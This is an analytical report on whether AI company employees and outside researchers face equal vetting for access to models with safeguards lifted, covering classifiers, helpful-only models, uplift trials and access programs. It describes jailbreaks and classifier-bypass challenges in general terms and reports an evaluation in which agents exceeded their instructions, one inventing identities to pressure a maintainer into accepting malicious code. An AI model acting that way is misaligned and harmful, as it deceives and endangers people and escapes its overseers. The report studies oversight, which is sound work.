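# Do AI company staff meet the same test as outside researchers for access to unrestricted models?

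## How safeguards are lifted, and for whom

Anthropic, OpenAI and the other companies that build the most capable AI models put safeguards on them, meant to stop the public from getting help with tasks such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. They lift these safeguards for certain people. A biologist at a drug company may need answers that the safeguards would block, and the developer's own researchers need to know what the model can do without them. An exemption is permission for a named person or organisation to use a model with some or all safeguards lifted. Outsiders apply for exemptions through procedures that the companies describe in public, at least in part. Employees get theirs through internal arrangements, about which the companies have published far less. Whether the two groups face the same test, and whether they should, depends first on what the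 safeguards are and what a person gains when they are lifted.

### Refusal training and blocking classifiers

The older safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer teaches a model during training to decline requests for dangerous help. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. When Anthropic explained the protections on its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it counted refusal training as part of the baseline that all its earlier models had.

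Refusals alone are fairly easy to get around. People use jailbreaks, which word or disguise a request so that the model answers anyway. The best jailbreaks are universal, meaning that the same one works on many questions. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), effective universal jailbreaks were then public knowledge for most models that relied on refusals. Developers have since made refusals harder to get around. OpenAI reports that on a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, while its Astra model refused 91.5% and let through about one in twelve.

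The second layer is a blocking classifier, a separate model that scans the main model's inputs and outputs in real time and stops those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. When it introduced them in 2025, it aimed them narrowly at help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are much harder to get past than the first layer. In a public challenge against an early version, 339 people got past them on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four did so on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more.

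Classifiers also block harmless work, which a working biologist would run into daily. When Anthropic retrained one on newly found jailbreaks, the share of harmless questions it blocked in one graduate-level biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Developers remove the two layers, classifiers and refusal training, in different ways. A classifier sits outside the model, so the developer can switch it off for a single account and leave it running for everyone else. The model itself doesn't change and still refuses whatever it learned to refuse. Refusal training is in the weights, so to remove it the developer has to make a separate "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions but lacks the training to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes making such a variant whenever the company tests a production model. The variant for Claude Opus 4.6 refused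 almost nothing, even when its standing instructions were to refuse. It had also become more lenient in general, and when asked to grade the behaviour of other models, it was much more likely to approve of their cooperating with harmful requests.

Some models have only some of their safeguards lifted. Anthropic has lightly retrained Claude Gov, a version for United States government users with security clearances, to refuse less in classified work, and will serve it without requiring the classifiers. "Unrestricted" can therefore mean several things, and any comparison between staff and outsiders has to account for which safeguards are lifted. A customer exempt only from the classifiers has a more restricted model than an employee with a helpful-only one.

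### Why anyone needs them lifted

The simplest reason to lift safeguards is to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. Anthropic uses helpful-only models in its tests of dangerous capabilities to estimate the worst case, in which somebody steals the model or finds a very good jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has developers' classifiers switched off for the same purpose, as its *Incident Report* explains.

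Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, needs unrestricted access for judging the results. Most red-teamers work against the safeguards and so want them on, but Anthropic judged the quality of jailbroken answers by comparing them with a helpful-only model's answers to the same questions. On seven of the eight questions in the public challenge, the helpful-only answers contained more of the relevant detail, no doubt partly because the attackers moved on as soon as they had a passing score. Training a classifier creates a similar need, because the classifier has to learn from examples of the material it should block. Anthropic lists producing such examples among the uses of its reduced-refusal models.

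Those are mostly jobs inside a developer or a testing institute. Elsewhere, the people seeking exemptions are those whose ordinary work looks like misuse. A security engineer testing her own company's network makes much the same requests as an intruder would, and vaccine researchers have to ask how a virus behaves. No classifier can tell from the text alone who is asking, so an exemption relies on establishing the user's identity and purpose beforehand.

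### The two routes

Outsiders apply for access, and some developers run a trusted-access program, a formal route with published conditions. In 2025, Anthropic described its process as manual vetting of users whose legitimate business needs require access, with checks on the organisation and its information security. As of February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers, and a few hundred other users were exempt. These figures exclude Claude Gov, which was open in principle to anyone with the right clearance and access to the government's secret networks.

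Employees can use models that outside researchers cannot, because AI companies deploy some models internally before releasing them or without releasing them at all. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the company has released it. Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. Its August 2026 risk report discusses a model that is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and is for internal use only, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). No outside program would give access to that model, however good the applicant. An employee may well use an unreleased model with every safeguard running, so internal deployment is not in itself an exemption. But when the company lifts a safeguard for an employee, it can expose a stronger model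 than the same exemption would for an outside researcher.

Most of what the companies publish about internal use concerns the model. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it. OpenAI also monitors all of the model's work, including its written reasoning. The evaluation is a real condition on access, but it does not assess whether the employee is trustworthy. Anthropic likewise explains what its helpful-only models are for, and says it does not generally use them in Claude Code, its programming tool, or for everyday advice.

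Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company had extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier models as agents, that is, models carrying out tasks by themselves. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so an employee could presumably have done this before the controls were finished. Outside customers have no comparable way to get an exemption by accident. Contractors don't fit neatly into either group, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 of them had access with those filters off.

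### What an unrestricted model can do

How much this matters depends on what an unrestricted model lets a person do that they could not do otherwise. For biology, the best-known evidence is an uplift trial that Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical document that accompanied the model's release. An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task.

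The company recruited outside participants through two contracting firms and put them in groups of eight to ten. Everyone had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, and could use its research tools and longer reasoning mode. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

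| Group | Average score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that it would consider the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times, and that five times would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out serious danger, so it released the model with the stricter protections, including blocking classifiers.

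A score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. Every participant made at least one critical error, the groups were small, and a written plan does not test access to materials or laboratory skill, which may be the hard part. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, concluded that such tests give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, though the danger remains plausible. However, the 63% figure comes from a 2025 model. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6 because it had decided to reserve these expensive studies for models behind the frontier, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one long virology exercise, compared with 0.720 for Opus 4. Opus 4's successors probably add more to a novice's plan than it did.

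That trial compared an unrestricted model with no model at all. A smaller study, appended to Anthropic's safeguards report, compared an unrestricted model with a safeguarded one, which is more relevant to exemptions. Twenty-four people with a scientific background but no experience in biology had to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, despite an extra day to make up for technical trouble, and the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. Eight people per group is very few, and Anthropic warns against assuming the same of every jailbreak. But if the pattern holds even roughly, an exemption gives a would-be attacker something that a good jailbreak does not,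 so the decision about who receives one matters a good deal.

The evidence from computer security is newer and more dramatic. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated network on which testers measure how well a model can attack. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the model to find, and its defences were stronger.

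GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its completed runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated $50, by Constantin's account. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyberattack. OpenAI defines that level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human involvement, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

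The conditions favoured the models. AISI disabled their cyber safeguards and says the results do not describe the public versions. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A real company with alert defenders would be a harder target. But testing without safeguards is relevant to exemptions, because a person with a broad enough exemption has something close to the model AISI tested, rather than the version available to a criminal with an ordinary account.

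Models with their safeguards lifted can also be dangerous when the people using them mean no harm. In July 2026 AISI was running a routine evaluation, again with the developers' cyber classifiers off and this time with access to the open internet, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI found that the models had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

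The evaluators caused some of this, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended limits. But stricter vetting would not have prevented it, since AISI's testers were authorised to have the access and had no wish to attack anyone. AISI afterwards changed the conditions of use instead, with tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent while it runs, and tests designed on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

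## What equal treatment would mean

Treating staff and outside researchers equally could mean at least four things: giving them the same test, giving them different tests that work equally well, or leaving equal danger once both groups have their exemptions, measured either per person or as a total for each group. The per-person and total comparisons give different results, and a company can meet one of the four standards while failing another.

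Procedural parity means that employees and outsiders who want an exemption fill in the same application, and the same reviewers apply the same checks and limits to both. An auditor can verify this fairly easily with only the rules and a sample of the records. But a step that is demanding for one group can be meaningless for the other. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an outside organisation needs an established relationship with the company, which then verifies its legitimacy, its basic security and its history of complying with the usage policy. For an employee, the organisation under review would be Anthropic itself, so she would pass without the reviewers learning anything about her.

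Assurance parity allows different procedures for employees and outside researchers, provided that the company has equally good grounds for believing that each procedure prevents misuse. Assurance here means justified confidence, so it depends on evidence as well as on the actual risk. If the company kept detailed records of exempt outsiders' use but none of exempt employees' use, it would have less assurance about the employees even if both groups were equally safe.

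Remaining risk is the risk of misuse left after all controls are applied. Personal parity means that the average exempt employee poses the same remaining risk as the average exempt outsider. Group parity means that all exempt employees together pose the same total remaining risk as all exempt outsiders together. A company can't have both unless the two groups are the same size or nobody poses any remaining risk.

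Anthropic has judged access both by the risk from each person and by the total risk from everyone with access. It is willing to serve Claude Gov without classifiers to as many cleared government users as it has capacity for, and notes that millions of people hold the necessary clearances. Here it judges risk by how well the government has vetted each user and secured the networks, regardless of how many users there are. The company is more cautious about its other exemptions. It expects to grant more over time and wants to ensure that they don't add too much risk, which is a concern about the total. In 2025 it again considered group size when it decided that its security standard need not cover sophisticated insiders, partly because relatively few employees would be capable of stealing a model's weights.

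### The equivalent-assurance clause

The idea of assurance parity comes from a clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks that was in force from May 2025 until February 2026. For Anthropic's more dangerous models, the policy required safeguards that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic could share a version with reduced safeguards with "trusted users" if it set criteria for when such sharing was appropriate and demonstrated that an alternative set of controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and incident response procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps access controls for exempt users but not the wording about equivalence.

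The thinking behind the clause appeared earlier, in an October 2024 plan on Anthropic's page about the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). The plan describes vetting as a "compensating control", a protection that makes up for another that the company has relaxed. Vetting was to cover the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of what the partner wanted to do.

The clause doesn't specify what the alternative controls must be equivalent to. The natural reading is that they must be as good as the safeguards they replace, so that an exempt user under vetting and monitoring poses no more risk than an ordinary user behind the classifiers. On this reading the clause doesn't directly compare staff with outsiders, but if the company held both groups to that baseline and both met it, the two groups would also be equal to each other.

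The clause mentions only trusted users, so whether it covered staff has to be inferred. Anthropic defined its deployment standards as covering employees as well as customers. The policy's changelog also puts internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users in one category. For that category, the company would require access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive red-teaming it required for general access. So an employee with a helpful-only model probably fell under the same requirement as an exempt customer.

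The public evidence that Anthropic met the requirement is thin. In a table matching each part of the standard to the company's measures, Anthropic answered the trusted-user clause only with "Access Controls", which refers to its short description of manual vetting. The *Activating* report claims to have met the goal of establishing criteria, which is only half of the clause. The closest thing to an argument for the other half is a paragraph that deals only with customers. In it, Anthropic considered it unlikely that criminals would get themselves approved as a trusted customer or steal a real one's access key, because it vets such customers, monitors their use, watches for leaked keys and sets security requirements. The company keeps a fuller internal version of the safeguards report, which may well contain a proper comparison.

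### What equivalence would require

Showing equivalence would start with how well the original safeguards work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested the classifiers and found that they blocked every exchange from its own biology uplift trial. They also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples that the company had made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful questions. They blocked 72.3% of a virology test that leaves out some of the most clearly hazardous material.

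Anthropic gives no such figures for its vetting or monitoring, and a direct comparison would be misleading anyway, because classifiers block exchanges while vetting and monitoring stop people. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers, over weeks or months, to get serious help with a weapon. If each exchange were an independent chance, a monitor that flags only one suspicious exchange in ten would flag at least one out of thirty about 96% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a disguise that works once will probably work again. Still, a control that misses most individual exchanges could do reasonably well against someone who needs many of them, as long as somebody acts on the alert in time.

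To compare staff with outsiders, the company would need to know how likely members of each group are to attempt misuse and how likely the controls are to stop them. To calculate each group's total risk, it would also need to know how many of its members are exempt.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the senses of parity come apart. The calculation is:

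Unstopped attempts per year = N × p × (1 − d)

N is the number of people with an exemption, p is the chance that each of them attempts misuse in a given year, and d is the chance that the controls stop an attempt. Vetting mostly affects p, because it keeps bad candidates from getting access. Monitoring and limits on use mostly affect d.

Suppose that 10,000 outsiders and 2,000 employees have exemptions, and that p is 0.00001 per year for everyone. Suppose also that controls stop 90% of attempts by outsiders and 50% of attempts by staff. The expected number of unstopped attempts per year is 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.01 for outsiders and 2,000 × 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.01 for staff. Each group produces one unstopped attempt per century on average, so there is group parity.

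Per person, however, the remaining risk is 0.000001 for an outsider and 0.000005 for an employee. The average employee is five times as risky as the average outsider, and the two groups' total risks are equal only because there are a fifth as many employees. If the company doubled the number of exempt staff and changed nothing else, the employees' total risk would be twice the outsiders'.

One could reply that employees are more trustworthy than outsiders, so their p should be lower. The table varies only the p for staff. For comparison, the outsiders' p is 10 in a million, their remaining risk per person is 1 in a million, and their total is 0.01.

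| Staff p, per million | Remaining risk per employee, per million | Unstopped attempts per year, all staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.02 | Staff riskier on both measures |
| 10 | 5 | 0.01 | Group parity only |
| 2 | 1 | 0.002 | Personal parity only |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | Staff safer on both measures |

With these controls, employees have to be five times less likely than outsiders to attempt misuse before the average employee is as safe as the average outsider, because staff controls miss half of attempts and outsider controls miss a tenth. If the company raised d for staff to 0.8, employees would need to be only half as likely as outsiders to attempt misuse. At 0.9, they could be equally likely. A company that wants personal parity can therefore either tighten its controls on staff or rely on staff being less likely to attempt misuse.

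Parity also does not guarantee safety. If p were 0.001 for everyone, each group would produce one unstopped attempt per year instead of one per century, but the groups would still be at parity. A low risk per person does not guarantee safety either, because the total risk grows with the group. At the outsiders' remaining risk of one in a million, a million exempt users would produce one unstopped attempt per year, even though each was as safe as anyone in the original 10,000.

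The formula also has no term for how much harm each attempt does. In its August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic splits the risk from misaligned models (those acting against their developers' intentions) into the probability of an event, the expected harm if it occurs and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. Mowshowitz accepts this as a way to account for risk, "if you could measure these things". A harm term would also matter for exemptions, because employees may have stronger and less restricted models than exempt customers do. If an unstopped attempt by an employee did twice as much harm on average as one by an outsider, the staff in the original example would account for twice as much expected harm as the outsiders, despite the equal number of attempts.

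### Whether anyone could measure it

A company could estimate d by asking some trusted employees to imitate misuse, without warning the people who do the monitoring, and counting how many get caught. If 50 out of 100 were caught, d would be around 0.5, give or take 0.1. The experiment needs logs that somebody reviews, and a company may not have these even for outsiders. By February 2026 Anthropic had de-emphasised offline monitoring, the slower analysis of exchanges after they happen, because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. It still listed ongoing monitoring of exempt customers among its protections.

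Measuring p is nearly impossible because the event is so rare. A standard statistical rule is that if something hasn't happened in n tries, one can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. In the example, personal parity required a staff p of 0.000002. To show from their record alone that staff were below that level, the company would need 1.5 million person-years without an attempt, which would take 750 years with 2,000 employees.

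There has been one real attempt to look for misuse by a large group with access to models without classifiers. Contractors had access with the filters off for eleven months, and the setting that disabled blocking also disabled the logging of suspicious exchanges, so monitoring could not have stopped anyone. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the human users had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from elsewhere. Employees read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

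That is reassuring, but it does not show that p is as low as in the example. Even if all of the roughly 50,000 people had access for the whole eleven months and the review missed nothing, the 3/n rule only puts p below about one in 15,000 per year, a limit more than six times as high as the example's p. The Next Web describes employees reading some of the other transcripts but does not mention them reading the 757 from Anthropic's own teams, which would have been the most informative about staff.

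So the evidence on p will have to be indirect, and whether it favours employees is a separate, disputed question. Anthropic considers it infeasible to make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm from weapons built with AI help. When judging its safeguards, it settled for identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in each. A company could argue for assurance parity in the same way, by listing the most likely ways an employee could misuse an exemption and showing that the obstacles are as serious as those a customer faces. This argument would be weaker than a measurement, but outsiders could at least examine it.

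### Four hard cases

A red-teamer employed by an AI company needs a helpful-only model to judge how much a jailbreak has extracted. Her reason for access is excellent, so she would pass any sensible version of the procedure for outside researchers. The remaining risk is harder to reduce, because her ordinary work consists of requests that should raise an alarm. In the review of contractor transcripts, about 95% of the flags came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming exercises. A monitor that constantly flags legitimate work won't help much in catching the rare case that isn't legitimate.

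Limiting her tasks might help more. In its jailbreak bounty program, Anthropic lets outside hackers use their special accounts only for eight set questions. Those hackers are trying to get past classifiers that remain on, but the same limit would also suit an employee who is exempt from them, since any question outside her assignment would stand out. Assurance parity permits this kind of substitute. A company that cared only about group parity might not bother with it, because it employs few red-teamers and they add little to the total.

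A sales employee with no need for dangerous answers is a hard case for personal and group parity, the two senses based on risk. He may be just as honest as the red-teamer, and he'd be easier to monitor because he has no reason to ask about pathogens. His remaining risk could well be lower than hers, and adding him to the group would hardly change the total. Yet it would be odd to give him an exemption, because nobody would gain anything from it. Neither kind of parity accounts for benefits, but a procedure can if it requires a justification. Anthropic requires outsiders to have a legitimate business need, and its baseline security standard ties insiders' access to their job roles. The sales employee would not meet the requirement for outsiders.

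A developer may know more about the conduct of an outside evaluator who has tested its models for five years than about that of most recent recruits, so insiders aren't necessarily the better-known group. Such an evaluator has the established relationship and compliance history that Anthropic looks for. Her clean record can't show that her p is one in 100,000, for the same reason that the staff's can't, but it does show whether she looks after her access keys and keeps to the agreed terms.

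A clean record would not have prevented the incidents at AISI, though. Anthropic has since asked all outside organisations to agree to precautions when they test its unreleased models with weakened cyber protections. Assurance parity would mean equally strong conditions for employees who run the same tests, because the danger in these tests comes mostly from the model and the environment it runs in, and depends little on who employs the tester.

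The last case is a researcher who has just joined the company. A few weeks earlier, she would have applied for an exemption as an outsider, and might have been turned away because she had no established relationship with the company or history of compliance. Now she asks her manager for access. Her skills and intentions are the same, so her p hasn't changed, although the company may have learned something about it from her interviews and background check.

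In the invented example, the researcher's move from outside to the company would take her from controls that stop 90% of attempts to controls that stop half, so her remaining risk would rise fivefold on her first day. Group parity would still nearly hold. With 9,999 outsiders and 2,001 employees, the groups' total remaining risks would be 0.009999 and 0.010005, too close for anyone to see a reason to object. Personal parity would fail by a factor of five. Procedural parity would require her to complete the same application she would have made as an outsider.

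Under assurance parity, the company could still give her access at once, but it would have to show what makes up for the missing history. Perhaps she now works on a company laptop that records what she does, or can use the model only for an assigned project. Her employment contract might deter her a little from misusing the model, but so might the terms an outside customer signs.

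## Vetting: what outsiders and employees must show

Vetting means checking who a person or organisation is and deciding whether to trust them with access. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published parts of the test that outsiders face. The test varies a lot with the subject and the model, but often the AI company mainly examines the applicant's employer and relies on the employer to know the applicant.

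### Anthropic's biology exemptions

The manual review for Anthropic's biology exemptions covers an organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with the usage policy and its information security. The legitimacy check should stop front companies set up to get access. Information security matters because anyone who steals an exempt customer's access key also gets the exemption.

An organisation could pass all of these checks and still do work that makes the world more dangerous. For example, a laboratory that alters viruses to learn how they spread may be respectable, careful about the usage policy and very secure. In November 2025 Anthropic added criteria under which reviewers also assess whether an organisation's activities, or its intended use of Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. Anthropic has withheld some of the details for public safety, and it's hard to tell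 from the rest how often an applicant who met the old criteria would fail the new ones.

In the same month, Anthropic stopped exempting large organisations as a whole and began exempting individual employees who can show that they need an exemption. It still reviews the security of the whole organisation. Its description of the process doesn't mention any check on the employee's own background, which is presumably left to the employer.

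Most exempt users outside government may be people who passed a life sciences company's hiring process but whom Anthropic probably never investigated individually. One such company had up to 10,000 of the exemptions, and everyone else had a few hundred. Anthropic doesn't give the number in use, but if the company used all of its exemptions, its employees would make up more than nine in ten of the exempt users outside government.

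These figures date from February 2026. Anthropic published a second risk report in August, but the accounts of it in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web don't give a newer count. Anthropic has since started new programs, so the number has probably grown.

### Government users and security clearances

Every Claude Gov user needs a security clearance of Secret or above, which is the government's decision that a person may handle classified information up to a given level. Anthropic notes that clearance and network access require substantial initial and ongoing vetting. Users can reach the model only through isolated, government-accredited networks, and only from places that meet the government's standards for handling highly sensitive information.

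This route probably tests individuals harder than any other open to outsiders. But the government grants clearances to protect its secrets, not to prevent misuse of models, and a person who would never leak a document might still misuse a model. The two risks overlap a lot, since hidden loyalties or susceptibility to blackmail matter for both. As of February, Anthropic did not monitor use of Claude Gov, so its confidence in these users depended almost entirely on their clearances and on the networks.

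### Anthropic's newer programs

In 2026 Anthropic began releasing the same model in two forms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to rud.is, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block a broader range of requests. Mythos 5 was available by invitation through Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. The next versions followed the same pattern. Someone who passes the vetting for Mythos therefore gets the same model as the public, with fewer requests blocked.

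Anthropic announced two routes to Mythos 5.1, one for security work and one for biology. The security route, the Cyber Verification Program, accepts both individuals and organisations. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, George Liu describes applying to it and compares it to OpenAI's program, which he had also joined. The biology route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was still invite-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

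Biologists have had more trouble getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan for academic and nonprofit labs, in which the head of the lab verifies her position and can then add her researchers. This verification does not lift any safeguards. Fable still blocks professional questions about biology and drug development, so biologists and chemists on the plan have to use the older Opus models. Anthropic is working with the US government on a separate program for access to Mythos, and has enrolled the first participants.

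An invite-only program is hard to compare with other ways of granting access, because a scientist without an invitation hasn't been tested. If Anthropic invites people it already knows, the process may be more like the way employees get access than like an application, and being known to the company would matter more than meeting published criteria.

Anthropic requires less vetting when it lifts fewer restrictions. Hackers in its jailbreak bounty program, who still have to get past the classifiers, sign a confidentiality agreement and register with an email address from HackerOne, the company that runs the program. An average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025.

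Another small exception involves staff. Customers can retrain some of Anthropic's less dangerous models on their own data, which the company normally filters for harmful material. It switches off the filter only in a very limited number of cases, negotiated one by one, and considers only especially low-risk uses that involve company personnel. If those personnel are Anthropic's own, as they seem to be, the company is treating an employee's involvement as a safeguard in itself.

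### OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers

OpenAI's program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, now runs under the name Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI began to put less weight on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to expand access to thousands of individuals. Its current guide to Daybreak doesn't give the number of approved users, so it's unclear whether the company has reached that target.

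OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what an approved user gained at the time. When OpenAI asked for working attack code for a publicly known software flaw, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused. The version for approved defenders wrote the code and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. That version refused to run the attack on a live target and offered a safe way to check for the flaw. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and used it to break into a test service.

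By the end of November 2026 OpenAI had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware, and Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. The table is based on OpenAI's guide, and "Reduced" means the model refuses fewer security requests.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
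| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation has Red approval | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, after separate approval |

Red keeps some safeguards, so even a Red customer has a more restricted model than the one AISI tested. But it is the only tier that loosens the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest network in every completed run.

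### What OpenAI asks of an individual

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the program and pay for an eligible plan. Before starting the identity check, they must turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of login rules, and register a physical security key. The key must have a current certification under FIDO2, a standard for secure logins, store a secret that can't be copied, and send signed proof of its model during registration. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager isn't enough.

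Applicants then go through an identity check. Those who fail may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. Passing doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion measures usefulness more than honesty, and probably helps people with an established reputation.

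The requirements continue after approval. Existing users had to meet the security rules by 1 October 2026 or lose access. Anyone who turns off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose approval and must then verify their identity again. Someone who has lost every way of signing in can use a recovery key but must wait 48 hours to complete the recovery, which gives the real owner some time to notice a thief.

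These checks are fairly good evidence that the person using the model is the person who applied, but they reveal much less about what that person wants to do. A criminal with a genuine passport, no record and a security key could presumably pass the mechanical checks, and would then only have to get past the review of risk and intended use. An identity check may still deter such a person, because OpenAI would know whom to report.

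OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again under the current rules. It apologised for the disruption but did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed.

### What OpenAI asks of an organisation

Red is open only to organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its cybersecurity abilities and the work it wants to do, and request any other information needed to judge whether to trust the applicant. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

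Once OpenAI has approved the organisation, the customer's administrators choose which employees get access. For these customers, OpenAI may review the organisation instead of checking each user's identity. A penetration tester at a bank, who looks for security flaws by trying to break into the bank's systems, could therefore use GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals without showing OpenAI an identity document. An independent researcher could not get the same access even after showing an identity document and buying the right key.

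The rules on login security have differed in a similar way. In May 2026 OpenAI let organisations attest that their own login systems resist phishing, instead of using the account settings it required of individuals. It took organisations at their word, whereas it now checks an individual's key electronically. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for this, since a bank, for example, has a security team and a lot to lose if an employee misuses the model. But the arrangement works only if the organisation is as careful as it claims.

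To use GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model in the program, an organisation needs Red approval and then a separate approval for the model, and OpenAI verifies the organisation's security setup. Requests that the organisation's software sends directly to the model must come from approved internet addresses, so someone who stole an access key would also have to get inside the organisation's network.

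OpenAI's biology programs depend on organisations too. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses if they want to work with the company's mainstream models. GPT-Rosalind, a model for frontier life sciences research, has a separate access route. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. Biosafety controls are a laboratory's precautions against accidents and releases, so this is one of the few checks that concern the physical side of misuse.

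### What the companies publish about employees

The best public evidence about employees concerns the security of model weights. Anthropic's February report lists ten notable controls, several of which resemble OpenAI's requirements for individual customers. Staff log in with hardware keys. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can connect to systems containing the weights, and employees' devices run only approved software. Privileged cloud accounts require a fresh login every hour, and the systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations even when the credentials are correct.

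An outsider would find it hard to pose as an Anthropic employee under these conditions, probably harder than posing as an OpenAI customer with a security key. But Anthropic designed the controls to stop people from stealing the weights. An employee can use a helpful-only model through an internal service without handling the weights, and it isn't clear how many of the ten controls apply to her.

One of the ten comes closer to an admission test because it requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. A thief on the staff would therefore have to recruit or deceive a colleague. The other sensitive resources may include helpful-only models, but Anthropic doesn't specify this and has withheld part of the description. The control also depends on how seriously the second employee takes it. When Anthropic's staff review commands before Claude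 runs them, the company finds their review weak, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and staff stop paying attention. Reviewing requests from trusted colleagues could easily lead to the same inattention.

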